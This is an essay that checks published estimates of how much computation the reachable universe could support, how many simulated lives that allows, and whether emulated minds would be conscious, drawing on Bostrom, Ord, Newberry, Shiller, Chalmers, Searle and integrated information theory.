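Bradbury's Matrioshka brain has several layers. The innermost layer runs hot and computes with sunlight, the next runs on its waste heat at a lower temperature, and so on outwards. Suppose a layer at temperature T receives power L as heat from a layer at a higher temperature T′. It can turn at most a fraction 1 − T/T′ of this into work, which is enough to erase (L / k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T′) bits per second. When we sum over the layers, every temperature cancels except those of the star and the outermost layer. Adding layers therefore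 raises the limit only if the outermost one is colder, but it does allow a civilisation to use components that work at different temperatures.

Cooling the outer layer to a tenth of its temperature allows ten times as many erasures, but the layer has to be a hundred times as wide and have ten thousand times the area.

Bostrom's 2003 figure of 10^42 operations per second is about one hundred-thousandth of the Landauer figure of 10^47. It came from Bradbury's estimate for a roughly planet-sized computer built with molecular nanotechnology. At 10^42 operations per second, each operation uses about 4 × 10^-16 joules, or 130,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit. Real components waste energy, and an operation such as multiplying two numbers may erase thousands of bits. The Landauer figure assumes almost no waste and counts each erased bit as an operation. If each useful operation erased a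 thousand bits, the Sun could power only about 10^44 of them per second.

A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s performs roughly 10^12 low-precision operations per joule. The Sun could power about 4 × 10^38 operations per second on such chips, if enough of them could be built and cooled. Reaching Bostrom's 2003 figure would require chips a few thousand times more efficient, and reaching the 2014 figure would require chips several hundred million times more efficient.

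### The total of 10^85

With 10^47 operations per second for each of 10^20 stars, the reachable universe could support 10^67 operations per second. A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds, or 32 billion years, which gives a total of 10^85 operations. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, calls this a lower bound, equivalent to 10^58 emulated human lives.

Bostrom compares the total with the computing needed to simulate every nervous system in the history of life on Earth. He estimates that the simulation would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations, in a passage reproduced on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* page. Even at the higher figure, a civilisation could run it 10^41 times.

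Ord's numbers allow a separate check of Bostrom's figure. He estimates that all the stars in the affectable universe give off about 4 × 10^46 watts. At 300 kelvin, this is enough for 1.4 × 10^67 erasures per second, which is almost the same. There are more stars than Bostrom counted, but most are much dimmer than the Sun, which roughly offsets the higher count.

It is less clear that 10^85 is a lower bound. Ord puts the total energy of the region at about 10^70 joules, of which 31 percent is matter, and says that less than 0.001 percent of the mass will ever become starlight. That is at most 3 × 10^64 joules, enough for about 10^85 erasures at room temperature. To reach 10^85 from starlight alone, a civilisation would need to travel at nearly the speed of light and capture practically all the starlight there will ever be, including light emitted before it arrives. With probes at half the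 speed of light, Bostrom's lower star count gives about 10^83. So 10^85 can be a lower bound only if a civilisation also finds other sources of energy or more efficient ways to compute.

### What could raise it

Dropping a star's matter into a black hole could release more than fifty times as much energy as the star would ever give off as light. Only a small part of all matter is in stars, but Ord doubts that much of the rest is usable. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98 percent of all matter, and we have very little idea how to use dark matter or gather the gas.

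Computers could also erase fewer bits. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so its inputs can't always be recovered from its output, and the Landauer limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase the lost information. A reversible gate returns enough information to recover its inputs, so the limit doesn't apply to it. In the 1970s the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation reversibly. It keeps a record of its steps, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record without erasing anything. This takes more memory and more steps. The machine must also run slowly to avoid losing energy to friction or resistance, and correcting errors still erases bits. Engineers don't yet know how far reversible computing could raise the total.

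A civilisation could also wait for colder surroundings. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at 2.7 kelvin, and it cools in proportion to the universe's expansion. Ord calculates that it will be a trillion times colder in 500 billion years. After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature will stop falling at around 10^-30 kelvin, because an accelerating universe also produces a faint radiation that never fades. At that temperature, the same energy would allow 3 × 10^32 times as many erasures as at room temperature, raising the total from 10^85 to more than 10^117.

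In 2017, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed the "aestivation hypothesis", named after the summer equivalent of hibernation. They suggested that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible would gather resources early and then lie dormant until the universe is cold, when computing takes less energy, and that this might be why we don't see any aliens.

Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting gains nothing. Erasing a bit requires somewhere to put the disorder. If the only place is the background radiation, the energy needed falls as the radiation cools. But the universe today is full of matter that is far from its maximum disorder, and a computer could transfer one bit of disorder to that matter for each bit it erases, whatever the background temperature.

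Their objection removes the reason for sleeping through the warm period, but the total could still be far higher than 10^85. Ord also doubts the large multiplier, for practical reasons. Hardware may not work reliably at such temperatures. Each erasure would slightly warm the machine, which would then take a long time to cool, so computation would have to run extremely slowly on components that last for trillions of years or more.

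The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that any one observer in an accelerating universe could ever process at most about 10^120 bits. This limit follows from the lowest possible temperature and the energy that one observer could gather. At 10^-30 kelvin, erasing a bit takes about 10^-53 joules, so 10^120 bits would need 10^67 joules, a thousandth of Ord's total for the region. The limit applies to results that someone could bring together in one place, so civilisations in separate clusters that never shared results might together exceed it.

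### What could lower it

A civilisation whose spacecraft travelled at a constant 10 percent of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at light speed, which would reduce the total to about 10^82 operations. Below about 0.2 percent of light speed, its ships might be unable to escape the Milky Way's gravity. One galaxy with a few hundred billion stars, most of them dimmer than the Sun, would supply about 10^76 operations.

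Other civilisations may want the same galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg found that a civilisation that left any of about 2.6 million galaxies two billion years ago, travelling at half the speed of light, could have reached us by now. Apparently none did, which suggests that expanding civilisations are rare. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because if one had taken over our galaxy, humans would probably never have evolved and so would not be here to notice.

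In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2018), the physicist S. Jay Olson tried to take this into account by modelling 81 scenarios in which humanity appears at a fairly typical time, before expanding civilisations have filled the universe. In nearly all of them, the nearest visible galaxy-spanning civilisation is at least 250 million light years away. When civilisations expand at 90 percent of light speed, we should expect to see fewer than one, however far we look. A search of about 100,000 nearby galaxies found none, but we would expect that result in most of these scenarios.

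If we did see one, our prospects would be much worse. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, supposes that we spot a rival that is just starting to expand and set out at once at the same speed. While its light was travelling to us, its ships were following close behind. If they move at 90 percent of light speed, they have already covered 90 percent of the distance when we first see them. Olson's formula gives these results for a rival that we first see 3 billion light years away:

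| Speed of both civilisations | Volume we get, compared with having no rival |
|---|---|
| 30% of light speed | 55% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

We would do best if the highest practical speed were about three-quarters of light speed, because faster ships than that would help the rival more than us. If we saw two rivals, they could box us in on all sides. With both 3 billion light years away and at right angles in the sky, this happens at speeds above about 76 percent of light speed. Over a wide range of speeds, moving a rival from just outside our supercluster to 8 billion light years away changes our share by less than a factor of two.

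Hanson and three colleagues gave a more pessimistic estimate in their 2021 work on "grabby aliens", meaning civilisations that expand quickly and visibly change the regions they occupy. They argued that humanity has appeared surprisingly early, given how long some stars will last. They explained this by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving later species nowhere to evolve. They estimated that each such civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity gets only that many, the total falls to between 10^80 and 10^83. The estimate depends on contested assumptions about which observers we should expect to be. Olson, in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), calls collisions with rivals possible and even quite likely, depending on how far one trusts this sort of reasoning.

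Delay would also lose us more if we had rivals. Suppose that equally fast civilisations on all sides would leave us a region of a million galaxies, with a radius of about 640 million light years. If we start a year late, our border ends up closer to home by half the distance a ship covers in a year. At nearly light speed, we would lose about one part in 430 million of the region, more than ten times Ord's yearly loss. A percentage point of safety would then justify a delay of only about 4 million years, again before counting any risk from waiting.

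Distance also limits communication within a large civilisation. Olson calculates that if it expands faster than about 26 percent of light speed, more than half of its final territory will never be able to send a signal home. Near light speed, the share is seven-eighths. This doesn't reduce the computing available for simulated minds, because each galaxy can run its own. But the founders would have no way to check what happens in those regions, and no reason to settle them if they cared only about what happens at home.

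A civilisation might also use its resources for other things. Hanson has argued that competing settlers would "burn the cosmic commons". If expansion proceeds in many short hops, the frontier will increasingly belong to those who put the most into reaching the next star, and they may leave little behind. Sandberg asks in his 2018 technical report *Space races* whether even very aggressive settlers would leave much for consumption. His earlier scheme with Armstrong would launch probes directly at distant galaxies and need only two or three generations of them to reach every star, which leaves little time for this kind of selection. The launch would use only six hours of sunlight, but a group that wanted to arrive before its competitors would have reason to use far more energy to gain speed.

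## What one mind costs to run, and how many lives that allows

The reachable universe might supply about 10^85 operations. The number of lives this allows depends on how many operations each life takes, which nobody has measured. Published estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^30 or more operations per second, depending on the method and on how much biological detail a working copy would need.

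### Estimating a brain's computing power

One method scales up from nervous tissue that engineers already know how to imitate. The retina sharpens contrast and detects movement before it passes an image to the brain, and computer vision programs do similar work. Moravec estimated in 1998 that a program would need about 10^9 operations per second to match a retina, and that the brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. The scaling is the weak point, because a gram of cortex may do very different work from a gram of retina.

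Another method counts the signals between neurons, which are brief electrical pulses, called spikes, sent across junctions called synapses. In a 1998 article, Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and five bits per signal, which comes to roughly 10^17 operations per second. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), he gave a range of 10^16 to 10^17. He expected that good hardware could manage with far fewer operations, because the brain probably has many redundant parts to compensate for noise in each one.

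The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a version of the signal count. Carlsmith assumed much lower firing rates than Bostrom, at most about one spike per second on average, but allowed up to 100 operations for each spike that arrives at a synapse. This gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

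Carlsmith also used the brain's energy consumption to estimate an upper limit on its computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second under the Landauer limit. If each of the brain's operations erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that. Carlsmith found this argument fairly persuasive, though not airtight. Overall, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough, with less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21.

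The task here is to do whatever a person can do, given the right software. Copying a particular person's brain could take more computing power, but a newly designed mind might take less, because the brain's methods may not be the most efficient.

Newer estimates are similar or slightly higher. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a convenient unit, without claiming that this much computing would reproduce a mind. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates about 10^17 to 2 × 10^18 by one method and 6 × 10^18 by another. The first method assumes that every neuron fires at its physical limit, at least a thousand times a second, so it probably overstates the need. Most of these estimates multiply a number of cells or synapses by a rate, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that this approach is right.

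### How much detail a copy would need

In a 2008 report, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of biological detail. Modelling whole populations of neurons would take about 10^15 operations per second, and modelling every neuron's spikes about 10^18. Following the electrical activity in each part of each neuron would take 10^22. Adding the cell's chemistry raises the figure to 10^25, and tracking where its protein complexes are raises it to 10^30. Most participants at the workshop behind the report expected that a copy would need a level of detail between individual spikes and cell chemistry.

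The higher figures exceed the limit that Carlsmith derived from the brain's energy use. The two are consistent, because a computer can need an enormous amount of computation to work out what molecules do anyway. But the gap suggests that most of this computation would have nothing to do with thinking.

Zanichelli and colleagues give the number of operations that particular neuron models require. The simplest model of a spiking neuron adds up incoming signals, lets the total leak away, and fires when it passes a threshold. This takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for each neuron, or about 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 operations per second for 86 billion neurons. A more realistic model, which simulates the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, can take over a thousand operations per millisecond for each neuron.

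Synapses often take more computation to simulate than neurons because there are so many of them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, gives the number as 170 trillion. A typical simulation updates each synapse every tenth of a millisecond, which comes to 1.7 × 10^18 updates per second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that updating synapses only when a spike arrives could reduce the total computation by a few orders of magnitude.

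They find that a large AI cluster of the mid-2020s could probably run their moderately detailed model of a human brain, at least in theory. In practice, moving data between chips may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Their model also leaves out the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories. A person who could never form another memory would hardly be living the kind of life Bostrom had in mind, so simulating a full life probably takes more computation than their model does.

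### Bodies and surroundings

A simulated person also needs surroundings, but Bostrom argues that these would take little computing power compared with the brain. All of a person's senses together deliver at most about 10^8 bits per second, a billionth of his higher figure for the brain. The surroundings need only enough detail that nobody notices anything odd. A program could leave out the Earth's interior, store distant stars in highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when someone looks through a microscope. Computers are harder to simulate convincingly because their users would notice wrong answers, and Bostrom thought that simulating a society's computers might eventually take more computing power than simulating its brains.

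He was describing simulations that pass for reality. People who know they live in a simulation could accept much cruder surroundings, and many of them could share the same ones.

It's less clear how much of the body a copy needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether a faithful emulation must reproduce the original body. One side argues that it must, because the body's hormones affect mood and temperament. Critics reply that people can lose limbs or have parts of their ears replaced and still be themselves. If tracking average hormone levels is enough, it should add little computation, because those levels change over seconds or minutes, while a neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond.

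Bostrom estimated that simulating all human thought so far would take 10^32 to 10^35 operations. He assumed 100 billion people who lived 50 years each, but used three million seconds per year, about a tenth of the true number. With the correct number, his inputs give 10^34 to 10^37. This doesn't change his conclusion, because a planet-sized computer performing 10^42 operations per second would still finish in a tiny fraction of a second.

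### From 10^85 operations to 10^58 lives

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allowed 10^18 operations per second for one emulation, ten times his 2003 figure. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so a life of 100 subjective years would take

10^18 × 3.2 × 10^9 ≈ 3 × 10^27 operations.

Dividing 10^85 by this gives about 3 × 10^57 lives. Bostrom rounded the computation needed for one life down to 10^27 and got 10^58, which *Superintelligence 8* and Pablo repeat.

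The number of possible lives is inversely proportional to the computation each one requires. If a mind requires a million times as much computation as Bostrom assumed, the number of lives falls from 10^58 to 10^52. The table also shows the minimum power needed to run each mind at human speed and room temperature, if every operation erases one bit.

| Operations per second for one mind | Basis | Century-long lives from 10^85 operations | Least power per mind |
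|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central estimate | 3 × 10^60 | 3 microwatts |
| 10^18 | *Superintelligence* | 3 × 10^57 | 3 milliwatts |
| 10^22 | Electrical activity in each part of each neuron | 3 × 10^53 | 29 watts |
| 10^24 | A million times *Superintelligence* | 3 × 10^51 | 2.9 kilowatts |
| 10^30 | Locations of protein complexes | 3 × 10^45 | 2.9 gigawatts |

Even the last row gives far more lives than the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived. If a civilisation had only the Milky Way's 10^76 operations, and each mind needed a million times more operations than *Superintelligence* assumes, it could still run about 3 × 10^42 lives.

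The 2014 estimate is optimistic about how little power the hardware would need. In that estimate, a mind uses about a seven-thousandth of the power that a brain does. On today's AI chips, a mind that needed 10^18 operations per second would use about a megawatt. Bostrom's 2003 estimate was less optimistic. In it, one star's light powers 10^25 minds, which gives each mind 38 watts, or about twice what a brain uses.

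### Possible lives and expected lives

Bostrom's totals are the numbers of lives a civilisation could create if it survived, settled everything within reach, and used the resources to run minds. The expected number of lives is calculated by weighting each possible future's total by its probability and adding the results. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, points out this difference and tries to estimate the expected number for both biological people and what he calls "digital persons".

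Between his 2003 paper and *Superintelligence*, Bostrom published three more totals. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which the journal *Global Policy* printed in 2013, first considers people who never leave Earth. If a billion people live there at any time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 lives. For biological people throughout the reachable universe, he gives at least 10^34 life-years, or 10^32 lives. He then considers simulated minds in the same region, using his 2003 figures of 10^42 operations per second for a star and 10^17 for a mind. His cosmological inputs imply about 3 × 10^19 stars, and he has each of them last 5 billion years:

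3 × 10^19 stars × 10^25 minds per star × 5 × 10^9 years ≈ 1.5 × 10^54 life-years.

This agrees with his published figure of 10^54 subjective life-years, or 10^52 lives. But he also says that 10^54 life-years would take 10^71 operations, when the correct figure is about 3 × 10^78. He seems to have multiplied the number of years by the operations per second, leaving out the 32 million seconds in a year. The mistake doesn't affect his number of lives, but anyone who calculated lives from 10^71 operations would get a total about 30 million times too small.

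| Estimate | What it covers | Total | Possible or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Simulated minds in the Virgo Supercluster | 10^38 lives per century | Possible |
| Bostrom, 2013 | People on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 lives | Possible |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Biological people in the reachable universe | 10^34 life-years, or 10^32 lives | Possible |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Simulated minds in the reachable universe | 10^54 life-years, or 10^52 lives | Possible |
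| Bostrom, 2014 | Biological people on planets in the reachable universe | 10^35 lives | Possible |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Simulated minds in the reachable universe | 10^58 lives | Possible |
| Newberry, 2021 | People on Earth | 10^14 lives | Expected, if humanity stays on Earth |
| Newberry, 2021 | Biological people in the Solar System | 10^27 lives | Expected, if humanity settles it |
| Newberry, 2021 | Digital persons in the reachable universe | 10^54 lives | Expected, if humanity settles it and creates them |
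| Newberry, 2021 | All scenarios together | 10^30 lives | Expected |

Bostrom's estimate rose from 10^52 lives in 2013 to 10^58 in 2014 almost entirely because he assumed computers 100,000 times more efficient. He also assumed more stars that shine for longer, which more than offset his assumption that a mind needs ten times as much computation.

The 2013 paper says that the expected loss from an existential catastrophe is greater than 10^16 lives. If 10^52 lives are possible beyond Earth, even a one in 10^36 chance of those lives existing makes the expected number 10^16. The 10^16 lives possible on Earth aren't enough to support the claim by themselves, because humanity might die out early anyway.

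### Newberry's scenarios

In Newberry's first scenario, humanity stays on Earth for a million years with a population of 11 billion, the United Nations projection for 2100. At one century per life, that gives about 10^14 lives. A million years is roughly how long mammal species last. Human technology could cause extinction much sooner, but Newberry thinks the possibility of lasting longer matters more. A 50 percent risk of early extinction halves the expected number of lives, while a one-in-ten chance of surviving for 500 million years multiplies it by about fifty.

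His second scenario fills the Solar System. The Sun gives off about two billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so he multiplies the population by two billion, to about 2 × 10^19. He assumes this civilisation lasts 2.5 billion years, halfway between one million and five billion, which gives about 10^27 lives. Using the midpoint assumes that every duration in that range is equally likely. If each tenfold range of durations were equally likely instead, the average would be about 590 million years, which is still about a quarter of his figure.

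Newberry estimates the Milky Way's population by multiplying the Solar System's population by the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars. He gives the result as 10^25, but it should be at least 2 × 10^30. The same error affects his biological total for the reachable universe, which he gives as 10^46 lives in one place and 10^45 in another, partly because he uses a duration of 50 trillion years after deriving 2.5 trillion. Correcting the population would make his totals for both scenarios about 200,000 times larger, so these mistakes don't weaken his case that the future is vast.

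Newberry estimates the number of digital persons from energy use, so he doesn't need to know how many operations a brain performs. He assumes that a digital person could run on 20 watts, like a brain, and that 1 percent of the available sunlight goes to running them. On Earth, this would support about 85 trillion at a time. He gives 140 trillion because he divides by 12 watts instead of 20 in his footnote. The Solar System could support about 10^23, and the reachable universe 10^44.

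The 20 watts is a guess, though it's close to the 38 watts implied by Bostrom's 2003 figures. If digital minds were as energy-efficient as brains, the number of possible lives would be astronomical. Whether engineers could achieve that efficiency depends on how much computing a mind needs. If a mind needs 10^18 operations per second, they would need chips about 50,000 times more efficient than today's.

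Newberry also works out a total for a sceptical reader, who gives settling the Solar System a one-in-10,000 chance and rules out going any further. This reader expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital persons, who get a billion times as many lives out of the same resources. These inputs give

10^27 × 10^-4 × (1 + 10^-12 × 10^9) ≈ 10^23 lives.

Newberry's table gives 10^28, which exceeds the Solar System's biological total even if settlement were certain. His answer would be right if a ten-thousandth of resources went to digital persons, so he may have printed the wrong input. The billionfold efficiency is also doubtful, because it matches the ratio between his digital and biological populations for the Milky Way, where the biological figure is far too low. His Solar System figures imply a ratio of only about 10,000.

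The sceptical reader's corrected total is still a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived. Digital persons add only a tenth of a percent to it. The total depends almost entirely on the one-in-10,000 chance of filling the Solar System and staying there for billions of years. Someone who put that chance at one in a trillion would expect about 10^15 lives from space, only ten times as many as from Earth.

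His overall estimate of 10^30 expected lives is hard to reconcile with his own scenarios. Even a one-in-a-million chance of 10^54 lives would add 10^48 expected lives, so the total can be as low as 10^30 only if that chance is at most one in 10^24. He also considers the Doomsday Argument, which treats our early place in history as evidence against a vast future, but he doesn't think it undermines his estimates.

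### Forecasts for the next few decades

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Derek Shiller (2026) forecasts how many digital minds will exist each year until 2050. He estimates there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050.

Shiller counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows several of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. He chose these traits because people can observe them, and he leaves open whether such systems would have experiences. An AI friend that felt nothing could therefore be a digital mind by Shiller's definition without adding to Bostrom's total of worthwhile lives.

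His first method is to estimate demand by going through possible uses, such as virtual friends, assistants, workers and game characters, and estimating how many customers each might attract. His median estimates add up to about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The means add up to 12 billion in 2050, because there is a small chance that people will run enormous numbers of AI workers or simulated populations. Adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, and here it probably gives too low a figure.

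The second method estimates the supply of computing power. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can perform about 3 × 10^25 operations per second by 2050, and 0.01 percent of this goes to digital minds. A small language model uses about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second to process 100 words or word fragments a second. If each mind needs that much, this share is enough to run 2.3 billion minds.

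The result is close to the first method's, but it depends heavily on how much computing each mind needs. At 10^15 operations per second, Shiller's figure for a human brain, the same computing would support only about 3 million minds. At 10^18, the figure in *Superintelligence*, it would support about 3,000. Shiller still thinks the main limit will be how many digital minds people want, since there should be enough computing for most uses.

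These forecasts can't confirm or refute totals like 10^58, which concern what a far more advanced civilisation could do over billions of years. The forecasts also count individuals, however briefly each one runs. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so a billion of them would together have only about 36 million years of activity per year. The closest thing in his forecast to Bostrom's simulated people is "simulants", who would live continuously in virtual worlds. He considers them highly speculative because they serve no obvious need, but says they could be the largest group.

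## Whether a simulation would have experiences, and whether copies count

The totals of simulated lives depend on the assumption that each mind has experiences. On most accounts of well-being, a program that behaved exactly like a person but had no experiences could be neither happy nor miserable, so a galaxy full of such programs would contain no worthwhile lives. Even if simulated minds do have experiences, it isn't obvious that two identical ones count as two.

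### What Bostrom has to assume

Bostrom describes substrate independence as the thesis that mental states "can supervene on any of a broad class of physical substrates". A substrate is the material that carries out a process, and mental states supervene on physical states if the mental states can't differ unless the physical states do. On this thesis, a system with the right computational structures and processes can have conscious experiences, whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

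Bostrom needed only a weaker version of the thesis. A computer running a suitable program would have to be conscious in fact, but this wouldn't have to be a necessary truth. He also didn't assume that anything that behaves like a human has a mind. He wrote that it is enough if experiences would occur whenever a computer replicated the structure of a brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, for example neuron by neuron. He called this weaker version widely accepted and took it as given. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) put forward the full thesis only tentatively.

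The weaker version covers only brain emulations, so a civilisation that ran newly designed minds would need another reason to think those minds felt anything. It also does not specify how detailed an emulation must be, which greatly affects the number of possible lives.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls an argument by David Chalmers the strongest for substrate independence, though he rejects it. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside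 inputs. It leaves out what the components are made of.

The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon system could have exactly the same organisation as a person and yet feel nothing.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into that system in small steps, replacing a few neurons at a time with chips that respond to every input just as the neurons did. The person's organisation and behaviour would never change.
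3. Experience is present at the start and absent at the end, so it must either vanish suddenly at some step or fade gradually.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly. Replacing a single neuron could then switch off a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
5. If it fades, someone partway through has faint experiences but sincerely judges them to be vivid.
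6. It is very unlikely that a rational, attentive person with no mental impairment could be so wrong about their own experience.
7. So experience probably doesn't fade, and the silicon system is conscious after all.

Chalmers imagines a man called Joe, whose brain has been half replaced, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. People do sometimes make such mistakes, as when blind patients insist they can see, but Chalmers replies that those patients' reasoning is impaired, while Joe reasons as well as anyone.

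The philosopher John Searle suggested a different outcome, in which the patient realises with horror that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that there is nowhere for the horror to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are doing exactly what the neurons they replaced did.

Chalmers offers this as a case for plausibility, and there are ways to resist it. Mogensen, in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, appeals partly to vagueness. If there are borderline cases of consciousness, as there are of baldness, there may be no definite answer to what Joe is feeling, and so no definite mistake. Someone might also doubt that any chip could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers points out that his principle would still be true, because it concerns only systems that share the brain's organisation.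 But Bostrom also needs such systems to be possible.

The fading argument shows at most that the silicon system feels something. The system's experiences could still be very different from the original's, which would matter a great deal if it felt pain where the original felt pleasure. Chalmers adds a second argument to address this. If neurons and chips gave different experiences, someone would see noticeably different colours at two stages of the replacement that differ in at most a tenth of the brain. Surgeons could install a silicon version of that tenth as a backup, with a switch between it and the neurons. Each flip of the switch would change the patient's experience of an apple between red and blue, but the patient would notice no change, even while paying full attention.

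A brain made of chips still differs from a program on an ordinary computer, where one processor updates stored numbers in turn. Chalmers connects the two cases by imagining that the neurons are replaced with tiny people who each do one neuron's job. The people gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. Chalmers thinks that the causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, and that the experience therefore survives too. Many people who accept that a brain made of chips would have experiences will find this much harder to believe.

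### Simulation and duplication

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, had already described a similar person and drawn the opposite conclusion. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with others. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. The man is running a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

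Defenders of computer minds replied that the whole system understands, even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not know any Chinese. The defenders also proposed simulating the neurons of a Chinese speaker, which is close to what Bostrom has in mind. Searle then imagined the man opening and closing valves in a vast network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation reproduces the pattern of the brain's activity but leaves out its power to cause mental states.

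Searle compares a simulated mind to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet, and to simulated lactation, which produces no milk. He thinks the mind is as much a biological product as milk is. He allows that Martians might think without neurons, using different chemistry. But he argues that their brains would need the same causal powers as ours, and that no program supplies those by itself.

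A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, so the comparison with rain doesn't settle whether a simulated mind would have experiences. The dispute is over whether experience is more like addition, which a simulation can carry out, or more like rain, which it can only represent. Searle's examples mostly rely on the reader's sense that pipes couldn't think. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons do produce consciousness, though that seems just as strange.

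In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) try to specify what a simulation would have to share with a brain to have experiences. They argue that it must do more than match the brain's behaviour or have states that an observer can interpret as brain states. With a clever enough scheme, an observer could interpret a rock as performing almost any computation. If that were enough for a mind, the universe would already be full of minds, and leaving computing resources unused would waste nothing.

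Kanai and Ma require that the machine's own physical states affect one another as the brain's do, including when someone interferes with them. A film of a brain fails this test because altering one frame doesn't change the next. A stored wiring map also fails. Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer running an emulation would pass.

They prove that a system that passes has the same conscious properties as the brain, provided that consciousness depends on this kind of causal organisation. Searle would deny that it does. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. Their paper still shows that calling something a simulation is no argument against its being conscious, and that a critic has to identify what the simulation lacks.

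### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness requires a property that ordinary computers would lack. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory, and Christof Koch is a prominent advocate. *Consciousness* (2014) starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and derives what a physical system needs to have experience. The system's parts must influence one another so thoroughly that any division would destroy some of its causal power. The amount lost in the least damaging division, written Φ, measures how conscious the system is. Under IIT, a heap of sand isn't conscious, and neither is a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

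Proponents apply this test to an ordinary computer's physical hardware, in which each transistor directly affects only a few others. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that the machine would probably divide into many pieces with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. Some pieces might have a trace of consciousness, but the simulated person would have none. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and Koch apply this conclusion even to a flawless simulation of a human brain.

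Under integrated information theory (IIT), a silicon brain could be as conscious as we are if its parts were physically connected much as neurons are. Proponents of IIT could therefore accept Chalmers's conclusion about a brain made of chips but disagree with him about a single processor that does the same work.

Bostrom and Shulman lean against IIT because they think a theory of consciousness should help explain why we have the concept and talk about it. If IIT is right, an emulated philosopher would write the same books about the richness of experience as the original, for the same reasons, but have no experience. Kanai and Ma object to IIT's rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of description, the one at which its parts are most tightly integrated. If that rule is wrong, a computer could be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever its transistors are doing.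 No known experiment would decide between these views, because the emulation would behave the same way under both.

### The argument from living bodies

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. In his view, the brain perceives by predicting the causes of its sensory signals, and its most basic predictions concern the body's condition, such as its heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry. Those predictions help regulate the body and keep it alive, and we experience them as emotions and moods. The need for regulation extends down to single cells, which must keep rebuilding themselves to survive, whereas a computer doesn't have to do anything to go on existing.

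Seth also stresses that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, so one program can run on many machines. In a brain, activity continually changes the tissue that produces it, and it's hard to distinguish a program from the machine running it. If the brain has no separate program, an emulation may have nothing to copy.

Seth's objection would also apply to an emulation that included a simulated body and metabolism, since simulated cells keep nothing alive. Someone who agrees with him can also reject the second step of the neuron-replacement argument, because a chip that did everything a neuron does, including sustaining itself, might have to be a living cell.

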